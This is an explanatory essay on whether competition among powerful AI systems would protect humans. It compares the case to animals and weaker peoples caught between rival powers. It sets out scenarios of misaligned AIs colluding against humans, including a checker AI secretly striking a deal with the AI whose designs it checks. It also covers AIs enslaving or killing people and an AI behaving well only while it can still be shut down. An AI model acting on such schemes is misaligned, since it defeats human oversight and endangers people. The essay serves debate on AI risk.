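# Would rivalry among powerful AI systems protect humans?

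## What rivalry and protection mean here

The idea that rivalry among powerful AI systems would protect humans is part of a wider debate about what happens after AI systems outperform people at most things. Much of that debate concerns a singleton, an outcome in which one system grows strong enough to rule everyone else. Some people argue that having many such systems would prevent this. If several compete and none can defeat the rest, they say, each has to take the others into account, and humans can live safely among them. Critics reply that centuries of competition among human great powers have not made animals any safer.

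A powerful AI is an AI system, or a group of copies with the same aim, that outperforms humans at planning, research, trade and conflict. Rivalry means lasting competition among several powerful AIs with different aims, none of which can defeat all the others. In a multipolar world, several such AIs hold power and none rules. A third party is anyone who is affected by a rivalry but is not one of the rivals.

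A misaligned AI is one whose aims do not include human welfare, except as a means to something else. Some authors use the word more loosely. The law professor Peter Salib, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), applies it to any system whose goals overlap only partly with human goals. The stricter sense suits this question better because rivalry matters most as a safeguard when the AIs do not care what happens to people.

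### The hope that AIs will check one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expressed this hope in 1988, according to Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*. He saw institutions that control other institutions as a sign that "AI systems can control AI systems".

Sam Altman made a similar case in December 2015, just after he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether giving AI away to everyone would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones. He expected that, in the same way, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" (reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). He was far more worried about a lone AI with nothing to counteract it.

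The most persistent advocate of rivalry among AIs is David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist. In his part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), he advised people to make AIs compete by offering them electricity or memory space for pointing out one another's faults, since a rival AI may catch faults that no human could. He observed that people already do this with lawyers, hiring one clever and dangerous professional to hold off another.

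Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, listed what such a scheme would need. The top AIs must be separate individuals and must gain something by exposing each other. Those that grow while behaving benevolently should get to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, so that no competitor becomes too big. He expected some AIs to cheat, and he agreed with a reader who wrote that competitive games need rules and referees. In January 2026, he still described reciprocal competition as the only method that ever "tamed human predators" (Brin, 2026).

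Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, has developed this hope most fully. It argues that people have never settled their disagreements about values, so nobody should expect to write down good values for a superhuman mind. Instead of trying to design one benevolent ruler, it says, builders should preserve a framework in which many agents with different goals deal with one another voluntarily. Each agent would be small compared with all the rest combined. It would have a reason to uphold the rules because they let it trade for the others' specialised work, and it would face opposition from the others if it broke them. The model is the United States Constitution, whose framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about reaching an ideal government. They gave each official as little power as the job allowed and set institutions against each other.

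This is a serious argument, attractive mainly because it could work even if nobody learns how to give an AI good values. But most of it concerns what AIs do to one another. It needs a separate reason why humans would also be protected, and its advocates give different ones. Altman assumes that most AIs are good, as most people are, but misaligned AIs would have no particular reason to stop a bad actor who hurt only humans. Brin has humans hand out the rewards, which works as long as humans control the electricity. Foresight Institute counts humans among the traders the framework serves, but this gives an AI a reason to respect them only if they have something to offer it, or if cheating them would hurt its dealings with other AIs.

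### Who the rivals are

OpenAI and Google compete to sell AI models, and the United States and China compete to build and deploy them. In both cases the rivals are groups of humans, and the AIs are their tools. Musk seems to have had this kind of rivalry in mind in 2015, when he told Levy that "probably many is good" and that it would also be good to tie AI to individual human will as far as possible.

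Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, objected that everyone in the interview talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI as if it were a microwave oven. Perhaps nobody could use such a system. He thought spreading AI widely made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But if AI jumped quickly from weak to superhuman, there would be little time between the first useful system and the point where nobody controlled the AIs.

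The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes much the same distinction. The rivals are the AI agents if they bargain for interests of their own, or the humans who write their standing instructions if the agents have no interests. In the second case, those humans can still force one another into destructive competition.

The difference matters a good deal for human safety. When owners compete through obedient AIs, some humans are parties to the contest, and the AIs directly take their survival into account. Humans without an AI are third parties, but the owners are still human and also need breathable air and farmland. When AIs with their own aims compete, every human may be a third party, and the chapters below are about this situation. The first situation can become the second if owners lose control of their AIs. Brin would make this change deliberately, because he holds that the top AIs can't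 be rivals while a corporation or a politburo controls them. His scheme gives up the most direct form of human control so that the AIs can start to check one another.

Rivals are hard to count because AI software can be copied. Holden Karnofsky estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post, that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those copies would not all be separate rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats instances that work toward the same end as pieces of one AI.

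Counted that way, "many AIs" could be few. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, and concluded that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Ten rivals can still check one another, but none would be the small player among many that Foresight Institute describes, and they can make a private agreement far more easily than ten million can.

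### Three levels of protection

People who ask whether rivalry would protect humans may mean different things by "protect". The minimum is that humans stay alive. A stronger standard is that they also keep their property and a decent living, so that nobody takes their homes, savings or land without consent or payment (expropriation). The strongest is that humans keep political control, meaning they still make the rules, including the rules for AIs.

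An argument can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another. A powerful AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps healthy, but that need alone gives it no reason to pay them well or let them vote. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that a shared law could secure human property, but he expects humans to have only a "comfortable if not central place" in the world that results. Even if his argument is right, humans would still have lost political control. Many foreign residents live under a mild version of this arrangement today, since they can have a bank account and a flat but have no say in the government.

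Authors also differ on what counts as failing to protect humans. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. That includes a case where all humans are alive in captivity, which an author who asks only about extinction would count as successful protection.

The levels also depend on each other. Owners who have no political control rely on whoever enforces the law, so their property is safe for as long as the enforcers find it worthwhile to protect it. But a decent living does not require humans to keep their present share of the world's wealth. They could live well on a small share of a much larger economy, provided that share includes enough land, energy and food.

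### Three ways the hope could fail

Critics of the hope make three claims, often in the same breath, and each calls for different evidence.

One is that the rivals would combine against humans. Karnofsky considers the objection that wide access to AI would create a balance of power, and answers that the balance does not help if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on the total strength of the AIs against the total strength of the humans. Yudkowsky has long argued that AIs could coordinate unusually well. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version of what Yudkowsky expects, in which the AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it can hope for, and adopt a single set of goals that reflects the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might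 jointly build a successor that all of them trust. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. If AIs did merge like this, they would no longer be rivals and the world would no longer be multipolar.

Another claim is that the rivalry lasts but does nothing for humans. The AIs may scrupulously keep agreements with one another, but none of them has a reason to extend those agreements to people, so humans can be left out without any conspiracy. Yudkowsky and Soares also make this argument, comparing humans to animals, which human law protects only as far as humans choose. They keep it separate from their argument about merging. The two are easy to confuse because humans are left out of the deal in both, but AIs that leave humans out can still be rivals, with armies ready to fight each other.

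The last claim is that the rivalry lasts and itself harms humans. Foresight Institute, though optimistic, describes one way this could happen. If an actor sees that another will soon be able to take over the world, it gains by destroying the other first, and merely believing that a takeover is coming can be enough to make it attack. Foresight Institute uses this point to argue against any attempt to build a singleton. A lasting rivalry carries the same risk whenever one side seems about to pull ahead, and humans could die in the fighting even if no one targeted them. Rivalry could also harm humans more slowly. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition could force even well-disposed AIs to either drop their concern for humans or lose ground to AIs that never had any.

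The hope that rivalry will protect humans fails if any one of the three claims is true. But the claims do not all support each other. The more AIs distrust one another, the less likely they are to combine against humans, and the more damage their fighting is likely to do. A critic who argues that AIs would cooperate easily therefore weakens the case for a ruinous war between them.

The chapters below mostly assume that the rivalry lasts, and examine whether it would leave humans unprotected or harm them. History can do little to settle whether AIs would merge or one would win outright, because that is a forecast about technology. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a "hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge.

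### Focal points and commitment problems

In the study of bargaining, a focal point is a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. If two friends without phones lose each other in a department store, each walks to the main entrance. It may be a poor place to wait, but each expects the other to look there. Rival powers often need a boundary that works the same way, such as a river that both sides treat as the border. Powerful AIs that want to avoid constant fighting would presumably need such boundaries too, and it matters a great deal to humans which side their property would fall on.

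A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Suppose a café owner wants to install an expensive kitchen in rented rooms. The kitchen would pay for itself at the present rent, and the landlord would gain a busier building. But once the ovens are in and too costly to move, the landlord could double the rent. The landlord promises not to, and may mean it, but without a lease the café owner has no reason to rely on the promise and doesn't build the kitchen. A lease solves the problem because a court with authority over both of them can enforce it.

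Humans and powerful AIs may have no such court. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal models to argue that under present law the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property. Growing AI power makes the problem harder, because an AI that accepts fair terms this year may be strong enough to demand new ones next year, and both sides know this when they bargain.

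## The comparison with animals, premise by premise

The critics' comparison with animals strikes some people as obvious and others as silly, partly because its advocates seldom write out the steps. Written out, it runs like this:

1. A third party gains from a rivalry only if at least one of the rivals needs it, fears it or cares about it.
2. With regard to human states, most animals meet none of these conditions.
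3. Humans would stand to powerful AIs as animals stand to humans.
4. So rivalry among powerful AIs would not protect humans.

When a small country lies between two large ones, one neighbour may need its harbour, fear that its army would join the other side, or have voters with relatives there. If neither neighbour has any such reason to care, neither will mind much when the other takes a province, and having two neighbours makes the small country no safer than having one.

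The conclusion is compatible with humans surviving because the AIs never had a reason to disturb them, or because someone managed to give every AI good aims. Rivalry would not be what kept them safe in either case.

### Versions in print

Yudkowsky and Soares give a full version of the comparison in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that several AIs form a civilisation with property rights and a rule of law, and ask whether humans would be safe inside it. Human society has both, but it did not respect the property rights of dodos. Until fairly recently, people ignored even the property of humans from other cultures.

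Their other example is a city that the law puts under the control of ordinary mice, which make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The mice own most of the city's property, and the human residents must obey them and use the property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the humans to end up with almost all the power. Nobody could predict when the revolution would come or what form the next government would take, but anyone can see that the arrangement will not last.

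They use the story against people who take comfort from the fact that humans own nearly everything today. It would work just as well if the human residents were bitter rivals, since two families in the city could feud for generations without either considering putting the mice back in charge. The story is less convincing about weak owners in general. A baby can inherit a house and keep it, although any adult could outwit it. But adults care about babies and run the courts that protect their property, so this example offers little comfort to an owner whom nobody powerful cares about.

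Foresight Institute wants AIs and humans to deal with one another voluntarily. One objection, a shorter version of the animal comparison, is that voluntary cooperation has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which are bad at taking part in human society. Orangutans have specialised skills, which the division of labour seems to require, but nobody pays for those skills. The objection also extends to humans who do get to trade. People make systematic mistakes, so they may freely agree to deals that are bad for them, and a much cleverer partner could exploit this. Screening out such deals would require working out what is good for people, which is the problem Foresight Institute hoped to avoid.

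Point 34 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of lethalities, *AGI Ruin*, looks like one more version. He imagines 20 superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) with different goals, plus humanity, and expects an outcome in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot join agreements that depend on such reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but thought the point would not convince anyone who wasn't already convinced, and that Yudkowsky should probably have written more about it.

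A sceptic can reasonably ask for more support, because point 34 is a forecast that AIs will cooperate, and the animal argument needs no such forecast. In point 35, Yudkowsky goes further and says that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. Suppose humans ask an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips to check the designs of another AI that secretly wants to make staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, the two AIs have made a deal without the knowledge of the humans who set them against each other.

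The animal argument could hold even if all of this were false. Human states cannot read each other's minds, and they break treaties and fight wars, yet humans still drove the dodo extinct. Similarly, an AI that could not trust its rivals might still find a weapon that killed people without harming other AIs, use it, and go on competing with them. So evidence that AIs distrust one another counts against point 34 but does not answer the animal argument. Evidence that some AI needs people counts heavily against the animal argument, but less against point 34, because 20 AIs acting together could dictate the terms on which they got what they needed from people.

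### Harm without malice

People harm animals by using them, by taking over their habitats and by fighting one another nearby, though few of the animals harmed were anyone's enemy. Powerful AIs could harm people in much the same ways.

People harm animals most directly by using them, and they can send a cow to slaughter without disliking it. For humans, the nearest counterpart is forced work. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a student dissertation that on the whole favours rivalry, describes a worst case in which AIs first enslave humans and later, when they no longer need slaves, ignore the famines and diseases that wipe humanity out. An AI might also want the material that living things are made of. Soares argues this in *But why would the AI kill us?*, pointing out that the biosphere is full of energy. He recalled from memory, without rechecking, that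 burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. He does not think the survival of cows is much of a counterexample, because he believes one big reason people keep them is that nobody can yet reassemble their parts into something more useful.

Habitat loss requires even less interest in the victim. A farmer who drains a marsh to make a field may never have noticed the frogs. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* is hopeful because older forms of life often survived the arrival of newer ones by finding a niche. It suggests that machines, which do not need oxygen or organic food, could perhaps mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people.

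But machines do need energy. In 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considered AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. They would have to leave a gap for daylight to reach the Earth, and would lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's output by doing so. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could afford it, but he would say no unless he had some interest in what the money was for. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive would need little energy to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone on Earth could live on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the planet.

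The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks pollution is a likelier danger than loss of sunlight. In a comment on Soares's essay, he argued that very rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate and kill a lot of people incidentally. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AIs by about a month, and that killing humans would gain them between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for keeping people alive would lead the AIs to spare them. In this respect the comparison with animals may be too gloomy. People have to give up farmland and timber to save the orangutans' forest, and many who like orangutans won't give up that much, whereas an AI could spare humans while giving up almost nothing.

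Powerful groups give up more by sparing weaker creatures when they are fighting each other. Armies that shell a forest kill animals they have no wish to harm. Christiano thinks that conflict among powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If one AI controls everything, it gains almost nothing by finishing its projects a few days early. If several are fighting, moving a few days faster may win one of them a much larger share of all resources, so each has a reason to seize whatever it can, including the things humans need to live. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If the rivalry does last, then on Christiano's estimates, the AIs could well kill people whom a single indifferent AI would have little reason to harm.

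### Whether need, fear and care are the only protections

The argument starts from the premise that a third party gains from a rivalry only if a rival needs it, fears it or cares about it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* contains two apparent exceptions. First, an AI with no use for people might still stop another from exterminating them because it believes their extinction would benefit its opponents more than itself. Second, the AIs might be so busy with one another that they leave humans alone for a while, and humans could quietly recover some strength. The idea resembles a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

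Neither exception offers humans much protection. An army that wants to keep a bridge out of enemy hands can guard it or blow it up, and an AI that wants to keep human farmland or power stations from a rival has the same choice. In the proverb, the fisherman profits from the fight because he is stronger than the snipe and the clam put together. A weaker animal, such as a shrimp, would gain only a little time.

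A more promising exception is a rule that the rivals keep for their own sake but that also covers others. A tourist in a foreign city is fairly safe from robbers even if no resident needs, fears or likes tourists, because the residents want a police force anyway. Hanson's case for human property depends on something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs could apply the rule only to one another, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. It is unclear whether AIs could easily limit the rule in this way, so the premise needs an extra clause to allow for the exception.

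Being needed or feared also protects a group less than it might seem. Chickens outnumber people because people want to eat them, so being needed doesn't keep them safe. Fear can even prompt an attack. People in Britain feared that wolves would kill their sheep, so they killed all the wolves. Soares expects AIs to reason similarly about humans, who might build a second superintelligence after the first. He thinks taking humanity apart would probably be easier than defending everything against whatever people built next. Fear protects a third party only if attacking it would be worse for the attacker than leaving it alone. Rivalry may help a little here, since an AI that uses its strength against humans has less left to use against the other AIs.

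### Whether animals really do so badly

Optimists often bring up bees. Humans could probably wipe out bees, and bees sting people. But farmers need them to pollinate crops, so people keep hives and worry when colonies die. If a bee 12,000 years ago could have foreseen the rise of humans, it might have predicted the end of its kind. It would have been wrong, because it didn't know how valuable pollination would be to farmers. Humans may likewise be useful to AIs in ways that nobody has thought of yet. Pets are treated even better than bees, since a house cat gets food and veterinary care and provides only company.

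Bees and cats are exceptions to the premise that animals meet none of the conditions, as one would expect, since people need bees and love cats. Animals can also stop being useful. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. Bees would be in a similar position if someone invented a cheap machine that pollinated apple trees.

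Besides, neither case depends on rivalry. A single world government would have as much reason to look after bees as 200 separate governments do. The hope that AIs will find humans useful or lovable may be justified, but it applies as well to one AI as to ten.

Another defence is that humans ignore or avoid far more species than they set out to destroy, and AIs might treat people the same way. People swim away from jellyfish rather than fight them, and they never think about most plankton. But being ignored protects only species whose habitat nobody wants to use. People are about as indifferent to most rainforest insects as they are to plankton, yet the insects lose their homes when loggers arrive. Humans live beside the power stations, mines and factories that AIs would presumably want first.

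### Whether humans would be in the animals' position

The argument depends mostly on the premise that humans would stand to powerful AIs as animals stand to humans. The rest of the argument needs only minor corrections if this premise is true, but if it is false, we can't infer what would happen to humans from what happened to the dodo.

One clear difference is that humans can talk. People who hope that AIs will trade with humans often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, asked why not. She thinks ants could do useful work that nobody can get out of them by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing insects off crops or checking inside a wall for smoke. This contradicts the usual assumption that ants have nothing worth buying, and that humans could take it if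 they did. Grace estimated that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

The deal never happens because nobody can explain it to the ants. They can't find out what people want or that people would give them something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a message as simple as "leave the kitchen, and there will be a plate of honey in the garden" would benefit both sides. AIs and humans can exchange far more complicated messages, so the main thing that stops humans from trading with ants would not stop AIs from trading with humans. Even a creature with no skills has something to offer if it understands a warning, because it can get out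 of the way and nobody has to kill it.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while there may eventually be nothing people can do that AIs can't. Soares, replying partly to her, argues that an AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that AIs that think at least hundreds of times faster than people, and deal mostly with one another, would find little that people could do in return for favours. AIs might also coerce people instead of trading with them, because, as *why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody has to pay a trading partner whom they can force to work or whose resources they can take.

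So speech makes trade possible without making it worthwhile. Similarly, humans might be able to make contracts with an AI even if they could not check its promises by reading its code, as another AI might. People can't read each other's minds, but they make contracts every day by using deposits, guarantors and courts. It would be harder for humans to find something to put down as a deposit, and a court that the AI respected. Many peoples have signed treaties with stronger powers and lost their land anyway.

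Humans also build the AIs and start out owning everything. Dodos could not influence what sailors wanted, and real mice, unlike the mice in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, do not draft city charters.

People build the AIs, so they can at least try to make them care about humans. Soares accepts that an AI wouldn't kill humans if it enjoyed having them around, as some people enjoy having horses around. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI. Rivalry could make this harder, for the reason Millidge gives. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likewise predicts that selfish AIs will win out and behave like an invasive species, though it says altruistic AIs might turn out to be the fittest.

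Developers would also need a way to check whether they had succeeded. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes the "Shepherd Test", which assesses an AI by how it treats less capable agents. An AI that passed would recognise why it is wrong to domesticate humans, for instance by manipulating their preferences, and would avoid doing it. This is a sensible thing to test, but an AI that is kind to weaker agents while its developers can still shut it down may behave differently when they can't.

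Humans' other advantage is a head start. If AI improves slowly, AIs will do business under human law as they grow, and by the time they are strong, they may keep using it as a focal point, both with one another and with people. The standard reply is that a weak AI obeys the law because it would lose a fight, so its obedience is no evidence of what it will do when it can win. Even if AIs find law useful, they can write a new code that leaves humans out.

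The city of mice is meant to support that reply, but the analogy leaves out the period when humans would be strongest. Unlike mice, humans would start with armies, legal ownership of property and the ability to switch the AIs off. While these still gave them leverage, they could demand a small share of whatever the AIs later produced. The commitment problem arises again here, because the AIs might not honor the agreement once humans lost that leverage.

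It is also uncertain whether the gap in ability between AIs and people would resemble the one between people and animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the usual lesson, that the smarter species wins, rests on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards quite often kill them, and the smartest animal in a forest doesn't generally control it. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that other animals have not, and the post leaves open whether AIs would cross another.

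In the discussion below the post, several readers suggested that the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. AIs should be much better at this than people because they don't age and can copy themselves in minutes, while a human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train. The post's writer replied that being much better at it might matter less than being able to do it at all. Another participant imagined waking up for one day each month while everyone else carried on as usual, and expected to be completely overwhelmed within a few of those days. If most of the world's business ran at AI speed, this could be normal for humans.

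But the argument depends on whether any of the AIs needs, fears or cares about humans, not on a gap of that size, and we can't settle that by looking at animals. A rich country can neglect a poor one whose people are just as clever. AIs with only a modest lead might be able to do without people, and even a vast lead would do people little harm if the strongest AI cared about them.

The answer could also change over time. Early on, powerful AIs would probably need human workers to dig mines and repair power lines, so humans would be much more like bees than like dodos. If robots took over that work, people could lose this protection within a few years, even if the AIs' goals had not changed.

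## How animals and weaker peoples have fared between rival powers

A third party can do badly among rival powers even if the rivalry isn't the cause. A single seafaring empire would probably have wiped out the dodo about as fast as several did. A fair test would compare how animals or people fared among rivals with how they would have fared under a single dominant power. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so every answer involves some guesswork.

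### Animals in war zones

Daskin and Pringle, in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (2022), know of only two large-scale studies of how war affects animal numbers. One found that about 80% of land mammal and bird species lived in places that saw armed conflict between 1989 and 2018, and that threatened species with conflict in their range tended to be in decline. The other, their own 2018 study, covers 36 species of large plant-eating mammals in 126 protected areas in 19 African countries between 1946 and 2010.

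Few researchers had counted the same herds in both peace and war, so the 2018 study had to combine data from many sources. *Wildlife declines where wars rage*, an article that accompanied the study, explains the method. The researchers gathered population estimates from about 500 articles and reports. Wherever these gave comparable counts of one population at two or more dates, the researchers calculated how fast it was growing or shrinking. They then matched the trends to databases of where and when conflicts took place.

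In peaceful parks, the average animal population roughly replaced itself. One year of conflict every 20 to 50 years was enough to push the average below replacement, and nearly every population in the most conflict-ridden parks was shrinking. How often fighting broke out predicted these trends better than any other factor in the analysis, including drought and park size. The number of people killed made no significant difference.

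That last result is less surprising given that few of the animals die in crossfire. Hungry civilians and soldiers hunt them for meat, automatic rifles make the hunting easy, and rangers stop patrolling. In Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park, large herbivore populations fell by more than 90% during the civil war of 1977 to 1992. But few of the populations in the study died out completely, and Gorongosa's have since recovered strongly.

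Daskin and Pringle found mostly evidence that war harms animals, although it could also help them by driving people away and slowing the economy. Between 1992 and 2015, tropical forests disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with conflict as in peaceful ones, but that comparison did not adjust for population density. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, people fleeing the fighting cleared protected forest at twice the peacetime rate.

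This evidence compares war with peace, rather than rivalry with its absence. Rivals can stay at peace for decades, and a country with no serious foreign rival can have a civil war, so the African study bears on rivalry only where it turns violent. In those cases, it suggests that the worst danger to bystanders may come from the breakdown of whatever was keeping them safe. If AIs fought each other, people might be in less danger from the weapons than from losing electricity, food deliveries and police.

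### Accidental refuges

The best-known exception is the Korean demilitarised zone, a strip about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. Almost nobody lives there, and it is now home to white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and a goat-like animal called the Amur goral. Here the rivalry itself helped the animals, because if either side had won the war, much of the strip would presumably now be farms, roads and blocks of flats.

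The cranes benefit from the absence of people, but each army keeps people out because it fears the other, not to protect the birds. Elephants seem to have benefited similarly in Zimbabwe in the 1970s, when their numbers grew rapidly, supposedly because the war made the bush too dangerous even for ivory poachers.

Colombia shows how such a refuge can end. During its civil conflict, militias ordered people to leave up to 30% of the forest standing, because they needed the trees to hide themselves, their coca and their weapons. After the government signed a peace accord, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600% from 2017 to 2018. The wildlife was losing its refuge without anyone having turned against it, because the people who wanted the trees for cover had gone and farmers and developers wanted the land.

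Humans could not count on a refuge like this between rival AIs. Villagers can't grow much food in a minefield, even though cranes can live in one, and armies that shoot at anything suspicious would suspect people far more than birds.

### Whales under a treaty

During the Cold War, the rival powers were not at war with each other and had agreed to give whales some protection. Fifteen nations, including the Soviet Union, signed a whaling convention in 1946 because they wanted enough whales left to hunt. The Soviet Union cheated from 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales in all and failed to report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic they reported 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. So few humpbacks remained that whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close.

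Ivashchenko and Clapham mainly blame the Soviet planning system. Planners ignored the number of whales when they set targets. Crews who met their targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and a good year's catch often became the next year's target. An inspector on one fleet recorded getting two telegrams at once from Moscow, which objected to illegal catches in one and suggested an extra 12,000 tonnes of raw product in the other. A planner with no foreign competitors could have run the industry just as badly.

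But the rivalry also made things worse. When scientists or whalers asked awkward questions, officials told them that other countries were cheating too, and that any whale they spared would only enrich some capitalist fleet. The excuse was self-serving but had some truth in it. Japan also falsified its figures, though on a smaller scale. And while a profit-seeking owner of all the world's whales would have a reason to leave enough to breed, a fleet that holds back may just be leaving whales for its competitors.

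The lies also misled the other whalers. Soviet fleets were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reporting them as males. The International Whaling Commission, which set the rules, wrongly believed that males were in trouble rather than females, and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres so that whalers would catch more females, which are smaller.

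According to *What's the catch?*, no independent inspectors checked whalers' catch reports until 1972, and even then the inspectors missed some violations. The Soviet Union had opposed inspection for years. AIs might be better at monitoring one another, and could then keep an agreement to spare humans more reliably than whalers kept theirs. But they would still need a reason to make such an agreement, and whalers made theirs so that they could continue whaling.

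### Playing one empire against another

Unlike whales, weaker peoples could negotiate, and they often did so with great skill. In one version of the critics' argument, an imaginary prophet in a Native American nation notices that the European powers have laws to keep the peace among themselves. He advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties, join alliances and trust the balance of power, much as Hanson expects shared law to protect humans among AIs. On this view, the prophet would have been disastrously wrong. The Europeans kept fighting one another, yet they divided up much of the world between them and often left their native allies out of their agreements.

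For about 60 years, though, his advice would have worked fairly well for some nations. In the summer of 1701, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy based in what is now upstate New York, made peace with France and renewed their friendship with Britain. Both empires wanted to trade with them and to have their warriors as allies, or at least neutral. Both gave them goods such as cloth, tools and gunpowder, and neither could bully them without pushing them towards the other. The empires' wars still killed many Native people, including some who had wanted to stay out of them.

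France then lost Canada to Britain, and in 1763 it gave up nearly all its claims east of the Mississippi without consulting the nations who lived there. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back on gifts and gunpowder because he saw no point in buying the nations' friendship when no rival was competing for it. Nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio valley went to war with Britain that year and took eight of its forts. Britain resumed the gifts and banned settlement west of the Appalachians, but settlers largely ignored the ban.

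Native American peoples faced both France and Britain, then Britain alone, which makes this about as close to a controlled comparison as history gets. They fared better when there were two empires. But they also won concessions from Britain alone after the war of 1763, when they could still hurt it.

The rivalry returned when the United States broke away from Britain, but alliances with Britain gave Native nations little protection once Britain wanted peace. In the treaty of 1783, which did not mention Native nations, Britain handed the United States the lands of those that had fought on its side. In 1814, British negotiators asked for a Native buffer state between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand so that they could end another war. After that, no outside power competed seriously for the support of the eastern nations. Within 25 years, the United States had forced most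 of the large nations of the Southeast to move west.

Africans fared even worse. In 1884 and 1885, delegates from 14 governments, none of them African, met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming the African coast. By 1914, only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent. The rivalry probably sped up this loss of independence, because each power took territory partly to stop another from getting it first. Earlier in the nineteenth century, when Britain had less competition on much of the coast, it had mostly been content with trading posts and naval pressure.

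The imperial powers could also cooperate against Africans while remaining rivals. In Brussels in 1890, they agreed to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, still acquired rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. If Europe had acted as a single power, he would have found it much harder to get weapons.

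Siam, now Thailand, is perhaps the best example of a country that survived between two empires, with British Burma to its west and French Indochina to its east. In 1896, Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river valley without the other's consent. Both preferred a neutral country between them to a long shared border. Siam's kings were also building a government that could keep order, sign treaties and honour them, which left foreigners with fewer excuses to intervene.

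The 1896 agreement did not cover Siam's outlying lands. Siam had already given up most of Laos to France in 1893, and it later gave up western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain. The rivalry between Britain and France that saved Siam's heartland also helped to destroy the neighboring kingdom of Burma. Britain annexed the last independent part of Burma in 1885, partly because it feared that France was gaining influence there.

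### The record of buffer states

Single cases such as Siam or Burma can be picked to support either side, so a count across many states is more useful. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to disappear, after controlling for factors such as power and alliances.

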